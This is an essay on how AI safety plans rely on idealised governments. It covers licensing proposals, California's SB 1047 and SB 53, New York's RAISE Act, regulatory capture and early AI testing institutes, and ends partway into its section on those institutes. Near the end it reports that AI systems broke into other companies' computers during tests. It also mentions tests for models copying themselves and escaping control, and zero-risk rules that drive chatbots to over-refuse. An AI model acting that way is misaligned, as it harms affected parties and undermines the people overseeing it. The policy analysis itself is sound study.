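# How realistic AI safety strategies are about government

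## What AI safety plans assume about government

AI safety strategy means planning how to build very capable AI systems without losing control of them or giving anyone the means to cause mass harm. Most plans need a government to do something, such as approve models before release, ration computer chips, take over the leading AI project or sign a treaty with China. Each of these plans relies on assumptions, often unwritten, about how governments behave.

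In 2026, a complaint surfaced within the AI safety field that too many strategies suit the government people would like to have rather than the one in office. That year's dispute between the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and the AI company Anthropic provided a new example for this complaint.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can do) by the end of 2027, and 50% by the end of 2029. He gives a 50% chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, by the end of 2030. If the choices that matter come before superintelligence, they may well be made within about four years, mostly by people who already hold their posts, including Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ten years ago people could ask in the abstract what government and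 the private sector should each do about AI, but now they have to ask which decisions to leave to the Trump administration and which to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI.

That step is weaker than it looks, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's figures imply at least an even chance that AGI arrives after that date, and a better than even chance that superintelligence does. Although the current administration will make the early decisions, a later president may well make the final ones.

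The rest of the argument still holds, because it already allows for surprises. China may or may not invade Taiwan, the main source of America's new AI chips, and Congress may or may not be in open conflict with the president. A treaty to pause AI could be an excellent option in some of these futures, but it is hopeless if the United States and China are fighting. This is the case for a portfolio of strategies. Some measures, such as transparency rules for AI companies, help in many futures, while others, such as methods for verifying a pause, are vital in a few and useless in the rest. People in power also need a reason to adopt each measure. If every feasible plan carries a serious risk of catastrophe, the task is to pick the least bad one.

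### What each role needs

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, catalogues proposals for licensing regimes, pauses, controls on AI's inputs, new domestic agencies and treaties. Government has about six roles across plans of this kind.

Under licensing, a company needs a public authority's approval before it trains or releases a model. The authority first has to identify which models to review, which is difficult. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Those thresholds would have missed these models, even though they were clearly at the frontier. The authority then has to judge the model quickly and be willing to refuse a company with a lot of money at stake.

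Testing requires less legal power but nearly as much skill. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal framework, calls for "durable institutions" on top of voluntary commitments. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that marked up the blueprint, identified its centrepiece as a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body. But CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline for finishing its evaluation. CAISI's staffing and tools would therefore limit how effective the evaluation could be.

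Chip controls appeal to planners because computing power is easier to detect, count and withhold than training data or a model's abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the policies built on this idea and finds that each assumes technical feasibility without demonstrating it. A government that controls chips also needs customs officers, good intelligence about smugglers and a willingness to keep giving up sales.

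The remaining roles for government are larger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work on demand. To use it, a government needs people to keep watch, people with authority to act, and leaders willing to accept the cost and delay. Barnett and Scher treat the design of a good emergency response plan as an open research question.

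They also examine, and advise against, a US National Project, in which the federal government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. As owner or senior partner, the government would have to stay ahead of rivals without provoking a war, notice if its own project had become too dangerous, and refrain from using the result to seize power at home, even though it would be the plan's main beneficiary.

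A treaty signatory has to honour its commitments for a long time. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers can justify resuming it, which they think could take decades. If the halt lasted three decades, the United States would have to keep to it through seven or eight presidential elections.

### The six assumptions

Add these needs together and they describe an idealised government, one with six properties that real governments have in varying amounts.

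1. It is one actor with one purpose, so that its parts pull the same way. In 2026 state legislators introduced some 370 AI-related measures while, according to the Hoover Institution (2026), the White House was seeking preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

2. It has enough expertise and staff for the job. One participant in North Carolina's AI planning told the interviewers for *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) that some commitments "would require too much effort and human capacity" from those who had to carry them out.

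3. It serves the public and not organised interests. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, counts industry pressure among the causes of the European Union's shift from safety towards "competitiveness".

4. It follows stable procedure, using each power for the purpose and by the steps that the law lays down. A department in a quarrel with a company may instead reach for whatever power lies nearest, a worry that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic sharpened.

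5. It stays on course across elections. President Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to develop AI governance standards, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025.

6. It can bind itself, keeping a promise even after the people who made it would rather not. Chatham House notes that a new British government pledged AI regulation and then put its effort elsewhere.

Plans differ considerably in how much they require of government. A law that makes companies publish their safety policies can still work, though poorly, under a divided and understaffed government, because journalists and rivals will read the policies. A decades-long halt requires all six properties in the US and Chinese governments at the same time.

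### The nirvana fallacy

A plan may still be good even if the government it relies on falls well short of the ideal, because that government may be better than the alternative. An economic argument made more than fifty years ago is useful for thinking about the gap between real and ideal government.

Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) criticized a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow argued that private firms will invest too little in invention, partly because it is risky, so government or some other body not governed by profit and loss should finance it. Demsetz replied that examining only the firms cannot show whether government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter on Demsetz from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and awards the prize to the second.

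Demsetz called this habit the "nirvana approach", and economists now mostly call it the nirvana fallacy. It means comparing a flawed existing arrangement with an ideal one instead of with the alternative that would really replace it. Demsetz called the skating judge's error "the grass is always greener", and he found two more errors in Arrow's paper.

One was the free lunch fallacy. Arrow observed that the economy lacked certain contracts for shifting risk, and he judged the result less than optimal. In these contracts, a buyer pays a fixed sum and the seller delivers goods only if a stated event occurs. Demsetz answered that such contracts cost something to create and trade, and that their absence is not a defect if the cost exceeds the gain.

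Demsetz's other objection was that Arrow assumed people could be different. Insured people take less care, so insurers leave some risks uncovered, and Arrow counted this as a market failure. Demsetz treated carelessness as a cost like any other, so leaving some risks uncovered was no more inefficient than leaving iron ore in the ground when it is too expensive to dig up.

Demsetz proposed comparing real institutions with one another to see which comes closest to the outcome people want. He did not claim that markets always win, though his admirers sometimes overlook this. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that risk contracts cost more than they were worth, whereas the Fraser Institute chapter calls their absence "a market success". To support that conclusion, someone would have to measure the cost and check whether outsiders bear part of it, and with AI they might bear most of it.

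In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) found all three errors in proposals for regulating AI. Zhang argues that advocates of licences and audits describe the failings of profit-driven companies and then assume officials would do better, although officials often lack technical expertise and respond slowly. People who want a human to check an AI system's work make a similar assumption if they never ask how well the human performs.

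Zhang's free-lunch example is China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which list prohibited outputs so exhaustively that they amount to a zero-risk standard. This pushes providers to make their chatbots refuse requests, so users miss out on answers. The belief that people could be different appears in proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth, even though people also speak carelessly, and in rules that require fuller explanations from machines than anyone requires from human decision-makers.

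The diagnosis is useful, and Zhang acknowledges that it refutes no particular proposal. But Zhang also claims that companies under sufficient market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", which looks like the same fallacy in reverse. Zhang grants that self-regulation works especially well where users can see the improvement. Users can see when a chatbot is rude or wrong, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, so market pressure is likely to be weakest on the dangers that most AI safety plans address. Zhang's advice that people can live well with ordinary risks is reasonable for bias and misinformation, but much less so for irreversible catastrophes.

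### Incentives and capacity

According to public choice theory, officials can fall short of the ideal without being wicked or stupid, because they want to keep their jobs. The theory assumes that officials, voters and firms respond to their own incentives in politics as people do in markets. Demsetz offered the post office as an example. A better postal service seemed technically possible and economically promising, but politicians who feared losing office held back from improvements that might lead to layoffs.

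Organised groups do well under such incentives. When a rule is worth millions to a few firms but only pennies to each citizen, the firms will lobby and hardly any citizens will. The beneficiaries may even prefer a wasteful policy if the waste hides who they are. The Fraser Institute chapter gives the example of US rice subsidies, taken from a 1988 textbook by Joseph Stiglitz, an economist generally friendly to government intervention. Most of the benefit went to rich farmers. Flat cash grants would have been more efficient, but they would have shown everybody where the money was going.

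The best-known result about regulators is George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that Stigler regarded capture as the predictable outcome. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know more than the regulator, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

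Incentives can also push politicians towards safety. One who wants to be re-elected by voters afraid of AI has a strong reason to regulate it. But Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the safety movement uses too few of the means of changing politicians' priorities, and that the first thing it lacks is vocal, lasting public support. That argument describes a particular moment, and public choice theory gives no reason to think the movement's weakness is permanent.

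Even a government with excellent incentives may lack state capacity, the practical ability to carry out its decisions with the staff, money, expertise and legal powers it has. When a government fails to keep its commitments, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it lacked capacity or sincerity. In the North Carolina interviews, for example, participants blamed limited capacity and the threat of litigation, and the state's AI roadmap mentioned realigning existing funds. *Between Niti and Nyaya* acknowledges that growth politics and industry influence may also have played a part.

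The capacity a government needs depends on the task. Ball opposes a central AI regulator on grounds of practicality and political economy, but he thinks frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models of their time) are few enough to be fairly visible to the law without a massive increase in state capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five such laboratories and suggests that government could assess them faster itself than by waiting for a private testing industry to grow. A government might be able to supervise five companies even if it had no hope of supervising every business that uses AI.

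### Three ways to explain what a government does

Public choice theory explains what individuals want more fully than it explains how those wants turn into a decision. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the classic account of that process, uses competing models of how governments decide to explain a single event, the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962.

Most people unknowingly use a model that treats a nation as a rational actor, with one set of goals, one set of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. An analyst using this model reasons backwards from what a nation did to the goal the action must have served. On this account, President Kennedy and his advisers weighed six options in the Cuban missile crisis, from doing nothing to invading, and chose a blockade because it was firmer than diplomacy, less drastic than an air strike, and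 left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

Allison thought this hid too much. His organisational model describes a government as a conglomerate of "semi-feudal, loosely allied organizations", each with its own routines. Leaders can disturb these organisations but can't substantially control them. What the government does depends mainly on the procedures its agencies already had. In his bargaining model, the individuals near the top hold different views and different amounts of power, and their struggle may produce an outcome that none of them chose.

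Government decisions can be compared to moves in a chess game watched on a screen. An observer who sees only the moves will assume that a single player is following a plan. After several games, the observer might begin to suspect that separate departments are moving the pieces, each by its own fixed routine. Or several players might be bargaining over every move, and the one who controls the black rook might let a black knight be captured because the loss makes the rook the king's main defender.

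A plan for an emergency brake can make sense for a rational actor and still fail under the organisational and bargaining models. A rational actor would decide only on whether the danger justifies stopping. Under the organisational model, it matters whether any agency has ever rehearsed stopping a training run. If none has, the model predicts that the government will do something it has rehearsed, whether or not that fits. Under the bargaining model, the outcome depends on which of the people deciding would gain from delay.

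The rational-actor model is especially influential in theories of deterrence. Allison observed that Thomas Schelling, the leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, argued that a nuclear balance was stable by calculating what a rational opponent would do rather than by surveying past cases. Barnett and Scher describe an AI counterpart called Threat of Sabotage, in which states hold back AI development by threatening to wreck one another's projects. This requires security that keeps out terrorists but still lets rival states observe and interfere. Barnett and Scher doubt the arrangement would be stable because of problems with visibility. Allison's models give another reason for doubt, since one conglomerate of organizations has to make the threat and another has to interpret it correctly.

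*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examines the internal logic of Allison's three models and concludes that all three need substantial reformulation. The models are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a plan than as a way to predict what a government will do.

### Flawed governments and flawed companies

Demsetz's rule that real institutions should be compared with each other, rather than with an ideal, applies to arguments against government involvement as well as arguments for it. Anyone who rejects a plan because the government is divided, short of staff or open to lobbying still has to compare it with the alternative. If government stays out, AI companies make the decisions, and they have their own incentives.

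*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists ways those incentives can go wrong. Harm spills over onto people who are not the companies' customers. A race for market share skews research spending. An AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each has too little reason to pay for preventing it. Young industries full of venture-backed start-ups attract overconfident people, and the most overconfident bidder tends to win.

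*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, grants that companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, which would hurt their reputations and invite a regulatory backlash. But the threat of a backlash works only if the government is capable of regulating. Some of what looks like market discipline therefore depends on the state, and a comparison that credits all of it to the market overstates what markets can do without government.

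The military ambitions of governments are a harder objection to relying on them for AI safety than incompetence is. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments strictly regulated civilian nuclear technology while racing one another to build nuclear weapons. On this view, states with military ambitions would suppress the harmless uses of AI and preserve the worst ones. This is a serious objection to plans that make government the owner of advanced AI. It has less force against disclosure rules or outside testing, which give the state some information but no weapon. Leaving AI to companies would not keep it from armies either, since companies can sell to them.

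Ball's own proposal shows how hard it is to avoid relying on government. Competing private bodies would certify AI developers who opt in, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Government would authorise and oversee these bodies, and Ball includes safeguards against their competing by lowering standards. Officials would therefore still have to recognise a lax certifier and be willing to act. They would need some expertise and independence from industry, though less of each than a licensing agency would.

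Barnett and Scher rate four futures against four dangers, which is the right general kind of comparison. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under their Off Switch and halt, and the risk that a harmful regime becomes permanent as middling. Under today's light-touch arrangement, they rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as high and the other two as middling. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, but their ratings seem to describe each future once it exists, and a government can choose only what to attempt. An attempted halt might produce a working halt, a treaty that one side cheats on, or years of negotiation while the light-touch arrangement continues. A fair rating would weight these outcomes by their likelihood, and would rate the light-touch arrangement based on the companies actually operating under it.

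## Licensing advanced AI: from the 2023 proposals to state disclosure laws

Although licensing demands a lot of a government, it was a mainstream idea in 2023, supported by the head of OpenAI and senators of both parties. By the end of 2025, California and New York had enacted laws aimed at frontier developers, but neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

### What the 2023 proposals would have licensed

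Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) offered the most detailed plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 listed contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed regulating highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They wrote "could" because developers may not discover a model's dangerous abilities until after training it. They suggested that a regulator might start with models that take a very large amount of computing power to train, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

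A deployment licence would work much as drug approval does. The developer would have to show that a model met a set of safety standards before releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues thought a development licence, covering the training itself, might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally before releasing them. To get a development licence, a company might have to guard the model against theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each training run. American law already takes this approach to experimental aircraft and some dangerous pathogens.

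The regulator's evidence would come mostly from tests. Developers would test for dangerous abilities and check how reliably the model did what its users and makers intended, and outside experts would then probe it. The results would determine whether the model could be released without extra restrictions, only to approved users, or not at all. In 2023 the tests were immature, and the white paper described drawing out a new model's abilities as often an "art".

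Anderljung and colleagues recognized that government licensing could go wrong. They thought it was justified only for the riskiest work and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They warned that regulation can entrench dominant companies, and that a regulator without enough expertise would know less than the companies it oversaw and be easier to capture. Their suggested remedies included a cooling-off period before former regulators could work for those companies. But they declined to say which agency, new or existing, should do the licensing.

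Sam Altman gave a Senate subcommittee a shorter version in May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman told another senator that the scheme was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for the models that existed then.

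Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend people who were qualified. Congress did need help finding experts, but these experts would regulate the company that recommended them.

The senators seemed to like the idea more than they trusted government to carry it out. The law firm Pillsbury counted Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency. But Durbin doubted that Congress could respond quickly and with enough expertise, and Chris Coons said existing regulators lacked both money and legal powers. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which existing agencies could start enforcing sooner. Congress did not create the agency, and the next big attempt at a frontier AI law was in the California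 legislature.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill did not require a licence, though opponents often treated it as a licensing bill. Early versions set up a Frontier Model Division that would receive companies' safety certifications but could not approve or reject a model. The bill relied on a legal duty that the state's attorney general could enforce in court.

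The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would report safety incidents within 72 hours.

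Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024. Calvin summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for an advocacy group that supported the bill. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, gave its main tasks to an existing state agency under a nine-member board, and removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. They also required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which judges how a company behaved. This replaced the requirement to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which came closer to promising a result.

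The most important amendment limited when the attorney general could seek civil penalties, roughly to cases where critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings reported that Anthropic had asked for this change and that it significantly reduced the bill's protective power. Brookings slightly overstated the limit by applying it to all lawsuits, since the final text lists court orders as a separate remedy without the same condition. But as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant such orders only against a threat of irreparable injury, so a company with a careless testing plan and no accident yet would have had little to fear.

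Some of the amendments improved the bill. The earlier text had required companies to specify their tests before training, when they might not yet know which tests would be useful. The new text also required companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the state.

The concessions won over one company at most. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described a letter in which Dario Amodei set out the revised bill's advantages and drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government, fifteen months after its chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August, leaving only Governor Gavin Newsom able to stop it.

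Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

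Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. That law has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it also leaves out small specialised models. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of large companies. Newsom may have thought a crude threshold acceptable for a disclosure rule but not for a ban on release, which would be reasonable. Or he may have been more concerned about the burden on a Californian industry than his veto message suggests. He noted near the top of the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

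### What became law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. Legislators then narrowed the proposal a second time. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

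| | 2023 licensing plans | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Only with a government licence | No approval needed, but illegal at unreasonable risk | No approval needed and no ban |
| Safety plan | Must meet official standards | Must satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Company publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Yearly audit | Company discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
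| Shutdown | Regulator can withdraw the licence | Company must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the regulator | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | Loss of the licence | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New agency | New board and the attorney general | Existing state offices |

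Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model could have owed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

SB 53's central requirements are still useful. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Before SB 53 these frameworks were voluntary, and a company that abandoned one risked only some embarrassment. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks and report them, and it requires companies to provide regular confidential summaries of the dangers from models they are using internally.

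SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a report when someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in California, the company might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, which is a bad gap for a government that wants early warning.

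New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. According to *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states' measures, the version the New York legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required incident reports within 72 hours, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that replaced much of it with California's approach. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and put a new office in its financial regulator in charge of oversight. The act takes effect in January 2027.

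Of the two, only SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a record, and there is little in it so far. The first summaries of incidents, from California's Office of Emergency Services, and of whistleblower reports, from the attorney general, are not due until 2027. But outsiders can read the companies' frameworks, and at least one group has used them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53 the attorney general could in principle sue over what would otherwise have been only a dispute about a broken promise. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous wording itself, and a regulator that set its own standards would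 not have had to argue about what the company meant.

### How an industry gains power over its rules

California's frontier AI bills lost their strongest provisions before there was any agency for the industry to capture. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) fits this better than Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which assumes that a regulator exists. In Callander's account, politicians are in a race with an industry that is turning into an interest group.

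People mostly learn what harm a new technology does by using it, so a politician who wants the right rule has a good reason to let the industry grow first and learn from the results. But as the industry grows, it gains electoral influence, which Callander attributes to the number of people whose livelihoods depend on it, public sympathy for it, its money, and how its supporters are spread across electoral districts. Politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, regardless of what everyone else tells pollsters. By the time the politician has worked out the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Early companies can also lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods and keep newer rivals out.

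Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, whose firms became the largest political contributors of the 2024 American election cycle. AI companies and investors soon followed. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The first opponent it named was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

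A campaign against the sponsor of a frontier AI bill is a clear warning to other state legislators, but the spending doesn't show that donors get what they want. California's legislature passed SB 53 over the objections of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and the state senate had approved an earlier version 37 to 0. The industry weakened the bill but could not stop it. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and has funded the other side of the election fight.

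Economists have another model of why a company might ask for regulation. In 1983 Bruce Yandle pointed out that two groups benefited when American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban on moral grounds and argued for it publicly. Bootleggers had a financial motive to keep it in place, because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to work together to support the same law.

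In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers, who would welcome an expensive licence that newcomers can't afford. Altman's Senate testimony fits this story, but OpenAI later opposed a California proposal that was milder than a licence. Since then, the industry has mostly lobbied against state rules or for federal preemption. Anthropic is a better candidate for the bootlegger, since SB 53 largely required what Anthropic and its main rivals were already doing, so complying costs them little. Yet a bootlegger would want the law to hurt small competitors, and SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million exempts them from most of it.

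Callander suggests two ways to slow the industry down. One is to give AI regulation early to an independent agency, preferably a new one, that is harder for lobbyists to reach than a legislature. The other is to shape the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy are spread across different firms, which would then lobby against one another and reveal what they know. The second idea is in tension with his own earlier finding, which he cites, that policymakers have more trouble getting information about harms from firms when competition is stronger. Lobbying may bring out information that direct questioning does not, but he only sketches how.

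California decided against an independent agency. It dropped the Frontier Model Division in 2024 and, in 2025, the attorney general's proposed power to update the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. On Callander's account, this is a mistake because every update has to go back through the legislature, where the industry is strongest. Dean Ball, who wrote one of the best-known criticisms of SB 1047, thinks it removed much of the danger.

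### The regulator with too little to do

Ball made the argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, while the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill. He worried less about AI companies than about everyone else with political influence. He assumed that within ten or twenty years, perhaps sooner, AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also assumed that regulators respond to pressure from such groups, or from politicians whom those groups influence.

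He then asks the reader to imagine working at the division. If AI catastrophes are frequent, the FBI and other agencies will take over most of the work. If they are rare, the staff will have little to do except file safety certificates, and a new agency in that position will look for a way to prove its worth.

Suppose parents then begin to teach their children at home with AI, or move them to cheaper private schools that use it. Public schools lose pupils, and some staff lose their jobs. Teachers' unions are among the strongest political forces in California. The teaching models are probably the same general-purpose models the division oversees. The division has no authority over education, but legislators who control its budget start to ask whether the models are biased, follow the state curriculum, or might tell a child how to make a bomb. So an official rereads the company's safety certificate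 and questions whether the company really gave "reasonable assurance". The division sends a stern letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena and a lawsuit. The following year, grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers.

The story is persuasive because no one in it breaks the law or behaves especially badly, but it is hypothetical and depends on features that Wiener later removed. The August amendments abolished the division and replaced "reasonable assurance". They also addressed Ball's complaint that the division could set the threshold for modified models wherever it liked, by fixing a minimum cost of $10 million that no agency could lower. If AGI arrives around the end of the decade, which Kokotajlo thinks is about as likely as not, bureaucratic drift over twenty years is a smaller worry than having no competent regulator in the next four.

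Ball later supported SB 53, which is consistent with his essay, since a law that requires companies to publish their plans gives no official the power to hold up a model on behalf of a teachers' union. His support also suggests that the dispute over SB 1047 was partly about which powers to create, not just whether to regulate.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, expects ordinary political incentives to turn AI safety rules, especially those that require a permit, to uses their supporters didn't intend, as he thinks happened with environmental law. The environmental movement of the 1970s was about as successful as any AI safety campaign could hope to be. Its achievements included the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok argues that the law now obstructs the clean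 energy its supporters want. It has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and an established oil company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up can.

A commenter on the post replied that one bad law proves little, because others, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol, worked well. The commenter said Tabarrok would have to show that AI rules are more likely to resemble NEPA than these laws. Tabarrok answered that campaigning has side effects even when its demands are specific, because officials can use the fear it creates to justify quite different policies. Neither counted cases, and one example on each side can't settle the argument.

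NEPA requires a review rather than forbidding pollution, and it causes delay because opponents of a project can argue in court that the review was inadequate. A disclosure law could cause similar delays if anyone with a grievance could sue over a badly written safety framework. SB 53 prevents this by allowing only the attorney general to sue for penalties under its disclosure rules. An AI licence would give opponents a formal decision to challenge for every model, so Tabarrok's comparison is much more convincing for licensing.

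Aviation is the best evidence that strict advance approval can work. Regulators certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and scheduled flying has become very safe. But the system depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks. Crashes are public, investigators usually find the cause, and regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from. Even with these advantages, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI licensing agency would face the same temptation to rely on the companies' experts, probably from the start.

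Having no rule also carries political risks. At the 2023 hearing, Durbin recalled that Congress had shielded young internet companies from liability for what their users posted, to give them room to grow, and said he was not sure he was happy with the result. A reader of Ball's essay shared Ball's fears about a regulator but expected an AI scandal sooner or later. The reader argued that if politicians had no agency to turn to when it came, they would write a new law in a hurry, probably a broader one, under pressure from the same interest groups.

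## The public bodies that test and supervise AI in Washington, London and Brussels

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during tests, politicians could turn to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain, and the European Commission's AI Office. All three study the most capable models, but none is a licensing agency.

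Many plans assume a regulator with skilled staff, early access to every important model, the power to stop a dangerous one, and enough independence to publish results that embarrass its own government. The American centre has had good access to models but very little money. The British institute has the expertise but no legal powers. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but the strongest apply only from August 2026.

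### Washington: an institute with three names

President Biden's executive order on AI safety, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and the results of their safety tests. Within days the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory whose standards are mostly optional.

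The institute could not order companies to hand over their models, so it sought voluntary agreements. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not cover other frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

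President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The institute created alongside it survived, probably because it had so little power. It depended on a department's budget and the companies' consent, and a new administration could use both for its own purposes.

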